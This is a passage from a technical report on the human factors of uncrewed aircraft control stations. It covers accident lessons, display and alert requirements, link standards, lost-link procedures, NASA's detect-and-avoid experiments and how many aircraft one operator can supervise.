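| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 (33%) | Mission planning |

The Hunter and Pioneer needed an external pilot, who stood by the runway and landed the aircraft by sight with a handheld controller. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, its left and right were the reverse of the pilot's. The Shadow landed automatically, which avoided accidents involving an external pilot, but failures of its landing system contributed to six others.

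These percentages are rough because many of the records were single sentences and Williams classified them partly by personal judgement. The Air Force data covered only the most serious accidents, while the Navy list was much broader, so the Predator's high share does not prove that its control station was the worst.

Interface faults are not much easier to count in more recent data. Richardson, writing in 2025 about accidents from 2008 to 2019, notes that technical failures have caused the most accidents, and classes most of the human-factors accidents as unsafe acts. That category comes from a standard accident classification that Manning's team also used. Williams objected that their analysis drew attention to decisions and skills without revealing specific design faults. For example, the skipped checklist at Nogales would count as an unsafe act, but the totals would include no information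 about the lever.

Minor incidents could reveal more because they happen more often than crashes, but few records of them exist. To address this gap, Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021) used the critical incident technique in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, collecting detailed accounts of particular events from the people involved. The technique is good at finding hazards but cannot show how common they are.

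### How researchers derived requirements

Accident totals do not show what a display should contain, so researchers have mostly started from the pilot's tasks. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, ran two such projects, A7 and A10, neither of which produced FAA policy.

Pankok, Bass and colleagues (2017), in *A7 — UAS Human Factors Control Station Design Standards*, looked for the minimum a pilot would need to fly a fixed-wing aircraft of more than 55 pounds (25 kg) in ordinary US airspace. They broke climb, cruise, descent and approach into flying tasks and judged whether each needed the pilot alone, an automatic alert or automatic control. To find what information those tasks required, they searched research papers, regulations, accident reports and existing control stations, then sorted the information by how readily each item should be available. Experienced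 pilots reviewed the recommendations.

They concluded that a pilot could safely do all these tasks by hand, with automatic alerts for altitude and airspeed. The main addition to what a crewed aircraft needs was an autonomous mode for when the link is lost. They listed 29 pieces of information that a station should be able to display at all times, most of which would be familiar in a cockpit, such as altitude, heading and bank angle.

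The list has neither link status nor engine health, although the same report calls the strength of the data link critical. Pilots may still need both, since the researchers also had categories for information that need not be on display constantly. But a designer who treated the 29 items as a complete specification could build a station that always showed throttle position but not whether the engine was running.

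The project assumed good weather, one aircraft per pilot and no camera to operate. It left out automatic detect-and-avoid equipment and most component failures. Its requirements are based on expert judgement, and Pankok and colleagues recommended testing them with pilots in simulators.

Cerreta, Bruner and Snyder (2017), in *A10 – Human Factors Considerations of UAS Procedures and Control Stations*, compared procedures for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and recommended a minimum set of four pilot procedures and 46 operational procedures. These cover normal flight, emergencies, lost links and handovers between control stations. The team tested procedures in a US Army simulator to check whether the steps were complete and whether the station's controls and displays supported them. Such tests can reveal a missing display, because a pilot cannot check a reading that the station does not show. The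 final report separately lists the procedures that the team did not validate.

Babski-Reeves and colleagues did A10's work on the physical station. They found more than 150 articles, but about 85% dealt with displays, warnings and other matters outside their scope, and very few gave dimensions for a control station. They therefore drew on general office and military guidance, a 43-question survey and interviews with pilots. Their recommendations cover desks, chairs, lighting, noise and input devices for people from the 5th to the 95th percentile in body size.

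NASA's 2016 guidelines for remote pilot stations, by Alan Hobbs and Beth Lyall, focus on what differs from a cockpit and rely on existing cockpit guidance for the rest. They start with the tasks a remote pilot must perform, then cover the information and controls those tasks require. A later presentation by Hobbs and colleagues lists the main differences: the loss of natural sensing (a remote pilot cannot feel an engine stop or smell smoke), control by radio, the physical control station, transfers of control in flight, reliance on automation, and flight termination, the deliberate ending of a flight to protect people elsewhere.

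### Requirements for six functions

No agreed specification brings all this together. The minimum requirements below combine A7's recommendations, lessons from accidents, and what a remote pilot needs to intervene.

| Function | What the station shows | What the operator can do | What raises an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path | Position, height, speed, heading, attitude and planned route | Change the route, height or speed, or order a hold | Leaving the assigned height, safe speed range or route |
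| Automation mode | Active mode, its targets and its next action | Change or disconnect the mode quickly | A mode change nobody ordered, or a mode that can no longer do its job |
| Aircraft health | Engine, fuel, electrical power and transponder | Restart the engine or select a backup | A failure, with the most urgent first |
| Link status | Link quality in both directions, age of the data and lost-link plan | Change links and edit the plan | A weak or lost link, or a frozen console |
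| Traffic | Position, relative height and course of nearby aircraft | Turn, climb or descend without delay | A predicted conflict, or loss of traffic data |
| Emergency commands | Which aircraft will receive the command and whether it has obeyed | Hold, return, land, stop the engine or end the flight | A command that has failed or is still waiting |

**Flight path.** A7 is most detailed here. Its list includes eight reference speeds, such as the stall speed and the speed the aircraft must never exceed, so the pilot can see how much margin remains. Pankok and colleagues recommended no alert for drifting sideways off course, because in their scheme the pilot manages the horizontal path. An operator who has left the route to an autopilot checks it less often and needs such an alert more.

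**Automation mode.** The station has to show what the automation is about to do as well as what it is doing. Williams describes a Global Hawk that landed at an alternate airport and received a command to taxi. Unknown to the crew, a software bug had set the taxi speed in its mission plan to 155 knots. The aircraft accelerated and ran off the runway at a turn, and its nose gear collapsed. A speed display would have shown nothing unusual until the aircraft was accelerating.

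In a Hunter accident, someone on the ground crew had switched off the autopilot, and the flight crew had no display of its status. The Predator's head-up display also did not show whether the autopilot was on. While it was on, the pilot's flight controls had no effect. The pilot had the authority to take over, but doing so meant disconnecting the autopilot through four menus, a slow and awkward process that took about seven seconds on average.

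**Aircraft health.** An alert should identify the fault and its urgency. Cockpit designers commonly divide alerts into warnings, which need immediate action; cautions, which need attention soon; and advisories, which are for information. Operators at Nogales could not tell these apart from the single tone. Giving every minor fault its own sound would create the opposite problem, because few operators could remember all the sounds.

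When the Nogales aircraft lost engine power, it also shut down its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. Controllers could then no longer tell how high it was. The NTSB asked for a transponder that keeps working after an engine failure and a clear indication to the pilot if it stops. A7's list of constantly available information includes transponder status.

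**Link status.** A frozen console, a lost link and a failed engine can all make the aircraft seem unresponsive, but each needs a different remedy. Showing the age of the latest data would help the pilot tell them apart. If the age counter stops along with the rest of the display, the console has probably frozen. If the counter keeps rising, the link is the more likely cause. Fresh data showing a loss of height suggest a problem with the aircraft itself.

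The operator also needs to see the lost-link plan before the link fails. The pilot who set up the Nogales flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, although the airspace reserved for the aircraft began at 14,000 feet. The NTSB found that pilots did not know the path the aircraft would first take after losing its link, or what a wrong altitude setting could do. A control station that drew the plan on the map and checked it against terrain and permitted airspace would show the pilot such an error in time to correct it.

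**Traffic.** A7 leaves most of this function open. A remote pilot cannot look outside, so the display has to show where other aircraft are and where they are heading. Alerts have to arrive early enough to allow for the pilot's reaction time and the link delay. The display also has to distinguish an empty sky from a failed sensor, because both can produce a screen with no traffic on it.

**Emergency commands** have to be easy to find in an emergency and hard to give by accident. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*, a pilot in Nevada shut off a Predator's engine in August 2006 by pressing the wrong switch while retracting the landing gear. Williams cites a complaint that the key sequence for the Predator's lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine. Another Predator pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's working memory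 in flight.

A guard over the switch or a request for confirmation can prevent accidental commands, though it slows the operator slightly. Operators who see too many confirmations learn to accept them without reading, so confirmations are best kept for actions that are hard to reverse. The station can also refuse a command that makes no sense in the circumstances, such as clearing the memory of an aircraft in flight.

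A command that the crew gives deliberately can still reach the wrong aircraft. After one Shadow was damaged on landing, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft's antenna was broken and the command never arrived. The same control station then took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The station's software had still not received an acknowledgement of the earlier command, so it sent the command to the second aircraft, which crashed. The crew had skipped checklist items, and the station gave no clear sign that the command was still pending.

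Williams concluded that most of these aircraft are "commanded" rather than flown, so the interface should help the operator issue a command and confirm that the aircraft has accepted and followed it. In a handover, the receiving crew should know which commands their station will send as soon as it takes control. Neither the Nogales lever nor the Shadow's pending command would have met this requirement.

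### What the standards cover

Four published standards deal with different parts of the control station.

STANAG 4586 is a NATO agreement intended to let a control station work with aircraft from different manufacturers. It defines the format of messages between the station and the aircraft, and a module specific to each aircraft converts these messages to the format that aircraft uses. It sets out five levels of control. At level 1, a user receives sensor data indirectly, and at level 2, directly from the aircraft. Level 3 adds control of the payload. Level 4 adds control of the flight except launch and recovery, which level 5 includes. The standard covers the functions an operator interface must support but leaves screen design largely to the manufacturer.

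STANAG 4671 is an airworthiness code for military fixed-wing aircraft weighing between 150 and 20,000 kg. NATO adapted it from European rules for small crewed aeroplanes and added requirements for the data link and the control station, including its displays, controls and warnings. Of the four standards, it deals most directly with whether a fault in the station could endanger the aircraft.

MIL-STD-1472 is the US military's general standard for human engineering. It covers controls, displays, labels, alarms and working conditions for all kinds of equipment. Babski-Reeves and colleagues took some of their figures for lighting, screen contrast and ventilation from it. The standard is too general to specify what an operator must know about a particular aircraft's lost-link plan.

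ANSI/HFES 100, an American standard for computer workstations, covers keyboards, mice, joysticks and displays, along with furniture, posture and the surrounding environment. Waraich examined 20 US military control stations and found that their input and output devices were up to 98% similar to those in the standard. That supports using the standard to choose and arrange the devices. Waraich did not test whether stations that meet the standard have fewer accidents.

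Good ergonomics can prevent some accidents. Waraich describes a 2009 case in which an operator reaching for a trackball just after touchdown hit a key on the keyboard beside it. The keystroke changed the aircraft's destination and sent it off the runway. In another case, glare on a screen led an operator to misread a landing confirmation and stop the engine while the aircraft was still in the air. More space between the devices and better control of the lighting would have addressed both problems.

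A control station can be comfortable and legible and still have a control whose function changes from one console to another. The Nogales consoles followed a common principle of good design by looking alike and having their controls in the same places. This made it easy to overlook that the condition lever did something different on each. Adjusting the chair, desk or screen brightness would not have shown the operator that the lever was about to close the fuel valve.

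Interoperability has a similar limit. A message standard can ensure that an aircraft interprets a command correctly, but not that the operator meant to send it or meant it for that aircraft. The second Shadow correctly interpreted the order to stop its engine, even though the operator had not meant to send it that order. Compatibility can even add a hazard when operators move between aircraft whose similar controls behave differently, as the Nogales pilot had done.

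An airworthiness assessment should catch more of these problems if the people doing it consider how operators will actually use the station. They would have to examine a hurried switch from a frozen console as well as the failure of each component. The NTSB found that Customs and Border Protection had not required General Atomics to carry out a comprehensive safety assessment of the Predator B system.

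### ASTM's draft standard

ASTM International is developing a standard for human factors in control stations, *New Practice for UAS Ground Control System Human Factors* (WK90326). Its scope statement limits it to automated aircraft flying beyond the crew member's visual line of sight. ASTM will review existing guidance for crewed and uncrewed aviation and define a minimum set of requirements from it. It aims to keep the standard compatible with others from F38, its committee on uncrewed aircraft, and will explain any departures. Other documents will cover requirements specific to one person controlling several aircraft.

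ASTM's draft standard was still in development on 22 October 2026, according to Cedar News' *ASTM developing proposed human factors standard for UAS ground control stations* (2026). It will cover pilot interfaces, alerts, display formatting, controls, situation awareness and workload, and explain how to apply the requirements it brings together. Until ASTM approves and publishes it, manufacturers can use the draft to see what the committee is considering but cannot claim to meet a finished standard.

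## Delayed links, lost links and the time left to intervene

Even when a control station displays everything an operator needs, the operator's command can arrive too late. Messages take time to travel in each direction, and the operator needs time to notice, think and act. Together, these delays can exceed the time the situation allows.

### The time budget

An intervention has seven steps, and each uses some of the available time:

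1. The aircraft's message reaches the control station and appears on the screen.
2. The operator notices it.
3. The operator works out what it means.
4. The operator decides what to do.
5. The operator enters a command.
6. The command reaches the aircraft.
7. The aircraft responds.

In an invented example with illustrative figures, an aircraft sends a message that it will descend in 10 seconds unless the operator vetoes the descent. The message takes 1 second to arrive. The operator is looking at the camera picture and takes 3 seconds to notice the message, then another 5 to assess it. The veto takes 1 second to travel back. These delays use up all 10 seconds, leaving no time to make the decision or press the button. If those take even 1 second, the veto arrives after the aircraft has begun to descend, even though the operator was on the loop throughout and made no mistake.

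The link delay also makes a simple countdown misleading. If the station starts counting down from ten when the message appears, it overstates the operator's time by two seconds, because the message took one second to arrive and the veto will take another to reach the aircraft. A better countdown would start at eight and end at the last moment when a veto could still arrive in time. On a slower satellite link with a two-second delay each way, it would have to start at six.

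Designers also need to allow for slow responses. If the median time to assess a message is 5 seconds, half of all assessments take longer, so a window that just fits the median will often be too short. Lengthening the window helps when the aircraft can safely wait, but not when another aircraft is approaching, because the closing speed then limits the time available.

### How engineers specify a command link

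Transaction time is one of four measures that describe most of what an operator needs from a link. It is the time for a complete exchange, such as sending a command and receiving the aircraft's acknowledgement. A specification sets a maximum, after which the sender should assume that the exchange has failed and use another procedure. A veto arrives in time only if the one-way delay is short enough, and the operator must wait for the full transaction time to find out whether it did.

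For aeronautical data links in general, ICAO defines availability as the proportion of the planned time for which a system is available. Continuity is the probability that it will work without an unscheduled interruption during the intended operation. Suppose a link is planned to work for 1,000 hours but is down for one hour in total. Its availability is 99.9%, whether it fails once for an hour or 3,600 times for a second. With a single long failure, a one-hour flight has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the link partway through. With 3,600 short failures scattered at random, the chance of at least one interruption during that flight is about 97%. A one-second gap is harmless during most of a cruise, but it could take up the last second of a veto window.

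Integrity concerns undetected errors. If interference garbles a command and the aircraft rejects it, the operator can send it again. An order to climb to 3,000 feet that arrives as 8,000 and passes every check is much more dangerous.

Standards use these terms differently. EASA's *CS-ACNS* (2022), a European certification specification for airborne equipment, warns that its "continuity" corresponds to "availability" in another standard. It also classes the loss of the data link between an aircraft and air traffic control as a minor failure. That is reasonable for an airliner, whose pilots can still fly and talk on the radio, but not for a link that carries the pilot's commands to an uncrewed aircraft.

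The main American specifications for command links are voluntary standards from RTCA. DO-362 covers radio equipment for links with ground stations, and DO-377 covers the whole link system. Normally the system standard comes first and the equipment standard follows from it. RTCA reversed the order because an earlier committee closed before finishing its work, and the new one had instructions to deliver the equipment standard first.

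RTCA's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for C2 Link Systems Supporting Operations* (2023), or DO-377B, covers the link between the control station and the aircraft and how that link is managed, but not the content, priority or acknowledgement of the messages. It sets no fixed level of design assurance, because the right level depends on the aircraft's automation, its backup links, its energy in a crash and the number of people underneath. DO-377B does not apply to small drones flying under Part 107.

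The FAA has been slow to settle how it will use either document. It approves ground-link radios under a technical standard order, TSO-C213a, which sets their minimum performance. The FAA (2024) did not plan to update the order for the next revision, DO-362B, though manufacturers could propose using that revision. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) listed a future version of the order for DO-362B, and described DO-377B as a possible means of compliance once the Part 108 rule is final. By June the FAA (2026) had changed the DO-362B entry to "TBD". That month, DO-362B and DO-377C, the successor to DO-377B, were still in preparation.

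### A lost link from detection to recovery

The aircraft and the control station can detect a failed link only by the absence of messages, so each runs a timer that restarts with every valid message. The uplink and downlink can fail separately. If only the uplink fails, the operator still sees live data and normal video but can't control the aircraft. For the operator to know this, the aircraft has to report how long ago it last received a valid message from the station.

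If the timer is too short, the aircraft abandons its mission whenever a hill or a steep turn briefly blocks the signal, but a longer timer leaves the aircraft unsupervised for longer. At 120 knots, an aircraft with a thirty-second timer flies a nautical mile before it reacts.

Suppose the coastguard aircraft loses its link while searching offshore. The times are again invented. After three seconds, the station marks its data as stale. After ten, the aircraft tries its backup link. After thirty, it declares a lost link and switches its transponder to the lost-link code, which is 7400 in US airspace. It flies to a holding point and circles for ten minutes in case the link returns. Then it flies home by a preset route and lands automatically. Other aircraft might climb to regain the signal or head for a nearer landing site. RTCA published guidance on this behaviour in 2023 as DO-400. The FAA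 plans to use it only in an issue paper, a document that settles questions for a particular certification project.

The new transponder code alerts air traffic controllers to the lost link but does not show where the aircraft will go. The remote pilot has to tell them the aircraft's last known position and height, its lost-link route, when it will leave the hold, where it will land and how long its fuel will last. Controllers cannot give the aircraft instructions, so they move other traffic out of its way.

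If the link is lost, the pilot may have to contact air traffic control by telephone. Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues write in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy* that pilots today usually talk to controllers through a radio on the aircraft. A lost link therefore cuts off that conversation as well as the commands. They suggest direct channels between remote pilots and controllers where necessary.

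The link may still be unsteady when messages start arriving again, so the aircraft should keep to its lost-link route until the exchange has been stable for a set time and the operator deliberately takes command. Before that, the station has to obtain the aircraft's current position, fuel, mode and route, and discard any commands left from before the outage. The operator then agrees a new route with air traffic control, because controllers have been clearing a path along the old one. A harmless test command confirms that the aircraft is responding, as in a handover between stations.

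### Deciding before the flight

The pilot cannot send commands during the outage, so the aircraft has to be able to operate safely by itself, as Sakakeeny and colleagues put it. Someone must decide beforehand how long it should wait for the link to return, how high it should fly, which route it should take and what it should do if the runway is closed. For some aircraft, they must also decide when to abandon the flight and end it over empty ground.

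The operator has hours rather than seconds to think about a lost-link plan, but cannot know the circumstances in which the aircraft will use it. A plan can be wrong from the start, like the lost-link altitude at Nogales, or become wrong during the flight. The coastguard aircraft's direct route home may be clear in the morning and run through a storm by the afternoon. The operator should therefore check the plan whenever the route, weather or fuel state changes, since the aircraft could start following it at any moment.

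### What to show while data are stale

During an outage, a display is most dangerous when it still looks live. An aircraft flying at 120 knots moves about 200 feet in a second and two nautical miles in a minute, so after a minute without data, an aircraft symbol in its usual colour at the last reported position would be badly misleading.

The station should show the age of the data and fade old readings. It can mark the last reported position and, with a clearly different symbol, where the aircraft should be if it is following its lost-link plan. The area of uncertainty around the predicted position should grow with time, because the station cannot check the wind or the aircraft's health. The operator and air traffic control both need to know the plan's next step and when it is due, such as "leaves hold in 6 minutes".

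Traffic data from the aircraft's sensors also goes out of date, since other aircraft may have turned after the last report. The station should refuse any command it cannot deliver, or mark it as unsent. Otherwise, an operator could press "return home" and reasonably believe that the aircraft had begun to return.

### NASA's detect-and-avoid experiments

The standard for detect-and-avoid systems is the best-documented case of an interface standard built on measured response times. NASA ran a series of simulator experiments for the RTCA committee writing DO-365, the American standard for these systems. The committee needed to know how long pilots take to respond to approaching traffic and what the display must show to help them.

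Aviation rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, a phrase that a pilot in a cockpit can interpret by eye but software cannot. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, set out the definition the committee adopted. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when they are within 450 feet vertically, are on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and have a "modified tau" below 35 seconds. Modified tau estimates the time left before they come within 4,000 feet of each other:

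τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here r is the distance between the two aircraft, D is 4,000 feet and c is their closing speed. When c is 500 feet per second, or about 300 knots, τ falls to 35 seconds when the aircraft are about 18,400 feet apart, so the pilot has to act while the other aircraft is more than three nautical miles away.

In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues asked 12 military pilots to fly a simulated Reaper through Californian airspace while other aircraft flew into conflict with it. A basic display showed the traffic and gave alerts. An advanced one added the predicted point of closest approach, a recommended manoeuvre and tools for trying out a turn or climb. Each display came in two versions, one on a separate screen and one built into the pilot's map.

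With the advanced displays, the average time from the alert to the pilot's final command fell from 41.8 to 34.0 seconds. (The paper's text gives the saving as 13.79 seconds, but its averages differ by 7.79.) The pilots did not start entering a manoeuvre significantly sooner, but they then took 13 seconds instead of 22 to choose and enter it. The displays therefore helped more with deciding and entering the command than with noticing the problem. Putting the traffic on the map instead of a separate screen made no significant difference to the total time.

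In *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, Rorie and Fern (2015) then tested the advanced features separately with nine pilots. Recommended manoeuvres seemed to help most, but the differences in total response time were not statistically significant. The recommendations were also linked to the flight controls, so the experiment could not separate the value of the advice from the convenience of sending it.

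The committee then decided that the standard would not require the system to recommend a specific manoeuvre. Mueller and colleagues therefore tested four displays that gave less directive help, using 16 pilots. One display gave only information and alerts. Another added an arrow that the pilot could rotate to see whether a heading was safe. The other two showed coloured bands over the headings and altitudes to avoid. With information and alerts alone, pilots lost well clear in just under 20% of encounters, compared with about 10% with the arrow and 6% and 4% with the two band displays. The arrow and the better band display used the same algorithm, but pilots had to rotate the arrow to find what the bands showed immediately.

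A final experiment, *Validation of Minimum Display Requirements for a UAS Detect and Avoid System*, tested the draft requirements on separate and integrated displays. Fern (2017), in *Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations in Support of SC-228 Minimum Operational Performance*, brought the results together:

| Experiment | Displays | Response time after an alert | Losses of well clear |
|---|---|---|---|
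| Fern and colleagues | Basic; advanced | Mean to final command: 41.8 s; 34.0 s | 44% overall |
| Rorie and Fern | Information only; planning tool; recommended manoeuvre; both aids | Mean to final command: 16.8 s; 17.3 s; 14.2 s; 11.5 s | 23%; 16%; 8%; 5% |
| Mueller and colleagues | Information only; arrow; two kinds of bands | About 25 s when consulting air traffic control, 15 s when not | 9%; 4%; 3% and 0% |
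| *Validation of Minimum Display Requirements* | Separate; integrated | Median to first command, urgent alerts: 11.9 s; 8.1 s | 1.9%; 0.4% |

The loss rates are percentages of the encounters that would have led to a loss of well clear without pilot action. For the experiment with bands, Fern gives lower rates than Mueller and colleagues, but both report the lowest rates with the bands. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the scenarios and alert times changed.

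### From response times to alert levels

The experiment with bands gave the committee the figures it needed for the pilot's part of the time budget. Pilots took about 15 seconds to respond to an urgent alert, when they could manoeuvre without asking air traffic control. When they had to consult a controller first, they took about 25. Fern worked backwards from the closest point of approach, allowing 35 seconds for the well-clear threshold, 30 for the aircraft's manoeuvre, 15 for the pilot and 10 for air traffic control. The total of 90 seconds helped to set the range required of an onboard radar, at roughly six to eight nautical miles. The draft standard then had three levels of alert:

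| Alert | Average time before loss of well clear | Spoken message | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | 55 s | "Traffic, Monitor" | Watches for a change of course |
| Corrective | 55 s | "Traffic, Avoid" | Agrees a manoeuvre with air traffic control |
| Warning | 25 s | "Traffic, Maneuver Now" | Manoeuvres at once, then informs air traffic control |

A pilot who takes 25 seconds to respond to a corrective alert leaves 30 seconds for the aircraft to manoeuvre, which matches the allowance in Fern's budget. A pilot who takes 15 seconds to respond to a warning leaves only 10, so there is no time to talk to a controller. Fern's timeline includes link delay but gives no figure for it. A delay of two seconds each way would take up 4 of those 10 seconds.

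Mueller and colleagues found a similar limit. When the first alert came less than 20 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, pilots failed to prevent the loss in 40 of 75 encounters. Beyond 20 seconds, extra warning made little difference. Most of the losses with short warning happened because the other aircraft had manoeuvred late, so they reflect the time available more than the displays.

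The research led to a requirement for bands or similar guidance, and DO-365 appeared in May 2017. The current revision, DO-365C, dates from September 2022 and had a change published in March 2025. In February 2026 the FAA signed TSO-C211a, which uses DO-365C and its change as the minimum standard for detect-and-avoid equipment that it approves. The order also covers ACAS Xu, the automatic collision avoidance system planned for the Triton. Unmanned Airspace (2026) reports that the update adds a class of equipment for flights near airports. Another revision, DO-365D, was in preparation in June 2026.

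RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (DO-365C, 2022) excludes small drones flying below 400 feet. It also records some original committee members' concerns that no formal safety analysis had guided the work and that the standard set no overall level of performance from which to derive the detailed requirements. The FAA set up a panel to analyse when the equipment would be safe enough.

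The response times may be optimistic. The controllers in Mueller and colleagues' simulator were told never to refuse a manoeuvre, so pilots did not have to negotiate an alternative. The pilots also met six to eight other aircraft on each mission, whereas Mueller and colleagues expected real flights to encounter an aircraft without a transponder less than once every five hours. A pilot who has seen no conflicting traffic for hours may well take longer to notice the first alert.

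## How many aircraft one operator can supervise

The response times that shaped the detect-and-avoid standard came from pilots who were each responsible for one aircraft. Rorie, Monk and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-UAS HITL*, pointed out that this phase of NASA's research had not allowed for a pilot with several. According to the standard's figures, an urgent alert comes on average 25 seconds before the aircraft lose well clear, and pilots took about 15 seconds to respond. A pilot who gets urgent alerts for two aircraft at once and deals with them in turn will respond to the second after about 30 seconds, which is too late.

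For most of a flight, an automated aircraft needs nothing from its operator, so companies would like to have each operator supervise several. How many an operator can handle depends on how often each aircraft needs attention, for how long, and how many need it at once.

### The fan-out equation

Fan-out is an estimate of how many aircraft one operator can supervise. The usual equation uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave an aircraft alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then takes to restore acceptable performance, including the time to work out what is wrong.

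Each aircraft goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of aircraft that fit into one cycle:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a delivery aircraft can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. Each cycle lasts 140 seconds, which is long enough for seven interactions, so one operator can supervise seven aircraft (a fan-out of 7). At any moment the operator is dealing with one aircraft while the other six fly by themselves.

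Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) calculates fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, by dividing "activity time" by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot works effectively after a command. This formula agrees with the one based on neglect time if the robot keeps working while the operator deals with it. A car keeps working while its driver steers, but the driver can hardly neglect it, so its fan-out is about 1. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for months, so one person can look after a great many.

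Both times are hard to estimate. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing simulated robots at random and timing them until they reached a goal or got stuck. The results were much too high, because real users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or did not trust the robots with small problems. Interaction time tends to grow with the fleet, because choosing which robot to help and recalling what it was doing both take longer. An operator who needs 20 seconds per interaction when supervising one aircraft will probably need longer for each interaction when supervising seven.

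Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time an aircraft spends waiting for help. It may wait because the operator is busy with another aircraft, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. They counted both as waiting time (WT) and added it to the cost of each intervention:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each of the delivery aircraft waits 20 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 7 to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

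Cummings and Mitchell present this as an upper limit, not a prediction of what a particular person can manage. The equation is also somewhat circular because waiting time depends on the size of the fleet, so a figure measured with four aircraft may not hold for eight.

Even without any waiting, seven aircraft would keep the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four aircraft take up 57% of the operator's time and five take up 71%, so a 70% ceiling would also limit the operator to four.

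### When every aircraft needs help at once

These equations use averages, as if the aircraft needed help one at a time. If seven aircraft each needed help for 20 seconds in every 140, independently of one another, all seven would need it at once about 1/800,000 of the time. But a line of thunderstorms crossing the delivery area one afternoon could make them all need help at once.

Suppose the storm blocks all seven routes at once and each aircraft needs 20 seconds of attention. The operator reaches the second aircraft after 20 seconds and the seventh after 120, even though the average workload beforehand may have been comfortable.

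The delay is dangerous if it exceeds the time an aircraft can safely wait once it has a problem. If several aircraft need help at once and each takes 20 seconds to handle, an operator who must begin helping each one within 40 seconds can cover three, with waits of 0, 20 and 40 seconds. If the operator must finish within 40 seconds, the limit is two. Fan-out for the same aircraft was 7 or 4.

The limit should therefore be the number of aircraft one operator can handle during the worst event that could affect several of them at once and that the operation has to survive. Overload during routine flights might delay parcels, but in an emergency it could cause a crash. Months of uneventful flights with seven aircraft are no evidence of what would happen in a storm, because the operator never had to help all seven at once.

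Interference with satellite navigation, a failed phone network, a closed landing site or a software fault that every aircraft shares can affect a whole fleet, as weather can. Spreading the aircraft over a wider area gives some protection against local weather but none against the software fault.

Designers can raise the limit by making it safer for an aircraft to wait for the operator's attention. An aircraft that can hold by itself for five minutes, or choose a clear field and land, gives the operator time to deal with the others. But a drone with three minutes of spare battery cannot hold for five, and seven aircraft diverting to the same field would create a new problem.

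No single permitted ratio of aircraft to operators can suit every aircraft and airspace. In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, operators controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending partly on the automation. A drone that can land in a garden allows far more room for error than an air taxi whose supervisor has to answer air traffic control. A pilot directing uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit must also attend to their own aircraft. A regulator may still choose one number because it is easy to enforce, but that number will be too high for some operations and needlessly low for others.

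### What the experiments measured

Cummings and Mitchell tested their model with 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that required a new plan and the other had 13.

The participants worked with one of four kinds of decision support, three people to each:

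- a table of scheduled actions
- a graphical timeline of the same information
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes
- a timeline with automation that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds while operators worked on a problem and 35 seconds in queues. Including the delays in the equation cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The cut was still 36% when the automation did the arming and firing.

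The timeline with recommendations was meant to reduce operators' workload, but it unexpectedly gave them another task. They became absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods it predicted and neglected aircraft that needed help immediately.

Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that three people per design is very few. Their software inferred that an operator had missed a problem if the operator was doing nothing else, so it could have miscounted someone who was thinking without touching the mouse. The fleet was always four aircraft, so the experiment supplied waiting times for the equation but did not test whether people failed with more aircraft than the equation's limit.

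In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots each spent seven minutes at a time supervising fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. Some drones lost their satellite positioning and needed manual help. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
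|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The last row multiplies the one above it by the number of drones. The largest fleet had the highest total output, but most of the loss of safety awareness had already happened by 10 drones, when each drone was still nearly as productive as before. A company that added drones until total output stopped rising would go well past that point. Each drone may have been less productive in the 15-drone fleet partly because the fleet was running out of points to inspect, as there were only 532.

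Xu and colleagues had calculated a fan-out (the number of drones one operator can supervise) of 10.6 from earlier trials, in which a drone needed about 25 seconds of attention every 263 seconds. They call this an upper bound, because real links and real risks would lengthen the interventions, and they consider 5 to 10 drones more practical. The safety scores support the lower end of that range, which most of the professional pilots also favoured. One said five would be comfortable, ten would be pushing it and fifteen was only for a simulator.

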